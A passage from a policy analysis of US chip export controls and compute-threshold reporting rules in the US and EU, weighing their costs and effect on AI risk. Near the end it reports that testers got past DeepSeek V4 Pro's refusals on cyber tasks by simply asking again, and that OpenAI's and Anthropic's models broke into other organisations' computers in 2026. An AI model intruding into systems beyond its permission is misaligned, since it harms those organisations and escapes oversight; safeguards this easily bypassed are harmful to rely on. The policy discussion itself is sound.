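The chip controls were not the only cause, since the two governments were also in a tariff dispute. But if Lutnick was right, the United States gave up part of a security measure to recover supplies it had lost partly because of such measures. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the chip supply. That advantage is of limited use to the United States if China can cut off another material that American industry needs.

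American companies lost sales too. By May 2026, suppliers had asked to sell China about 2.6 million chips that BIS had not approved. At $20,000 each, they would have been worth about $51 billion. The real loss is probably much smaller, because memory is scarce worldwide and Nvidia could use it in chips for other customers.

### What governments learned from thresholds

BIS kept the reports it received under Executive Order 14110 confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether officials learned anything important from them or acted on it. The order also gave BIS no power to stop a training run, so officials would have needed another law to respond to an alarming report.

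The reporting duty may have ended too early. Among recent leading models, Epoch AI clearly places only xAI's Grok 4 above 10^26 FLOP, at a speculative 5 × 10^26, and xAI released it almost six months after President Trump revoked the order. Officials could still have learned about such models from the reports while companies were planning them, which was the reports' main purpose. The duty was also cheap enough that even modestly useful reports would have justified it. BIS expected its proposed rule to take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, which would cost $1 million at $200 an hour.

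In Europe, the European Commission's requests for information in August 2026 are the clearest sign of officials using their powers. The Commission did not name the companies it questioned, so outsiders can't compare the companies' answers with what they had already published.

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows that a compute threshold can leave out a capable model. Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute is 3% below the European threshold. The Commission allows developers an error of 30%, and might also count compute that Epoch AI did not include, such as the training of V4's separate expert models, so officials could reasonably place the model above or below the threshold. Yet AISI found that it performed about as well on short cyber tasks as a leading American model from five months earlier.

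AISI could find this out without a report on training compute because anyone can download V4 Pro and test it. For published models, a reporting duty adds little to what a good testing institute can learn. It is more useful before release and for models that companies keep private, because testers need the company's help to examine them. California's law covers some of these cases but has applied only since January 2026, and New York's begins in 2027.

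### Whether either reduced the risks of advanced AI

Berglas and Branwen had considered slowing AI everywhere, which would have meant restraining the American developers who were setting the pace. The export controls may even have helped those developers go slightly faster, because when chips are scarce, suppliers can sell American buyers the chips they can't sell to China. The reporting rules did not limit anyone's compute.

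A lead over China could still reduce risk by giving people time to prepare. AISI describes the lag in open models as a window for cyber defenders to act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The controls can claim only part of that window, because followers would lag behind anyway. If the controls have halved China's compute, the formula above credits them with only two or three months:

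ln 2 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.26 years

ln 2 ÷ ln 30 ≈ 0.20 years

The benefit also shrinks once a developer publishes a model's weights. AISI estimates that one attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with the American models it compared and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Chip controls do little to stop a small criminal group from running such a model, though they could do more to limit a government that wanted to run millions of copies at once.

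Loss of human control is a different danger, and it can come from the companies with the most compute. The European safety duties already applied when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, but did not prevent the break-ins. The Commission could not enforce those duties until August of that year, so the incidents are a poor test of what enforcement might achieve.
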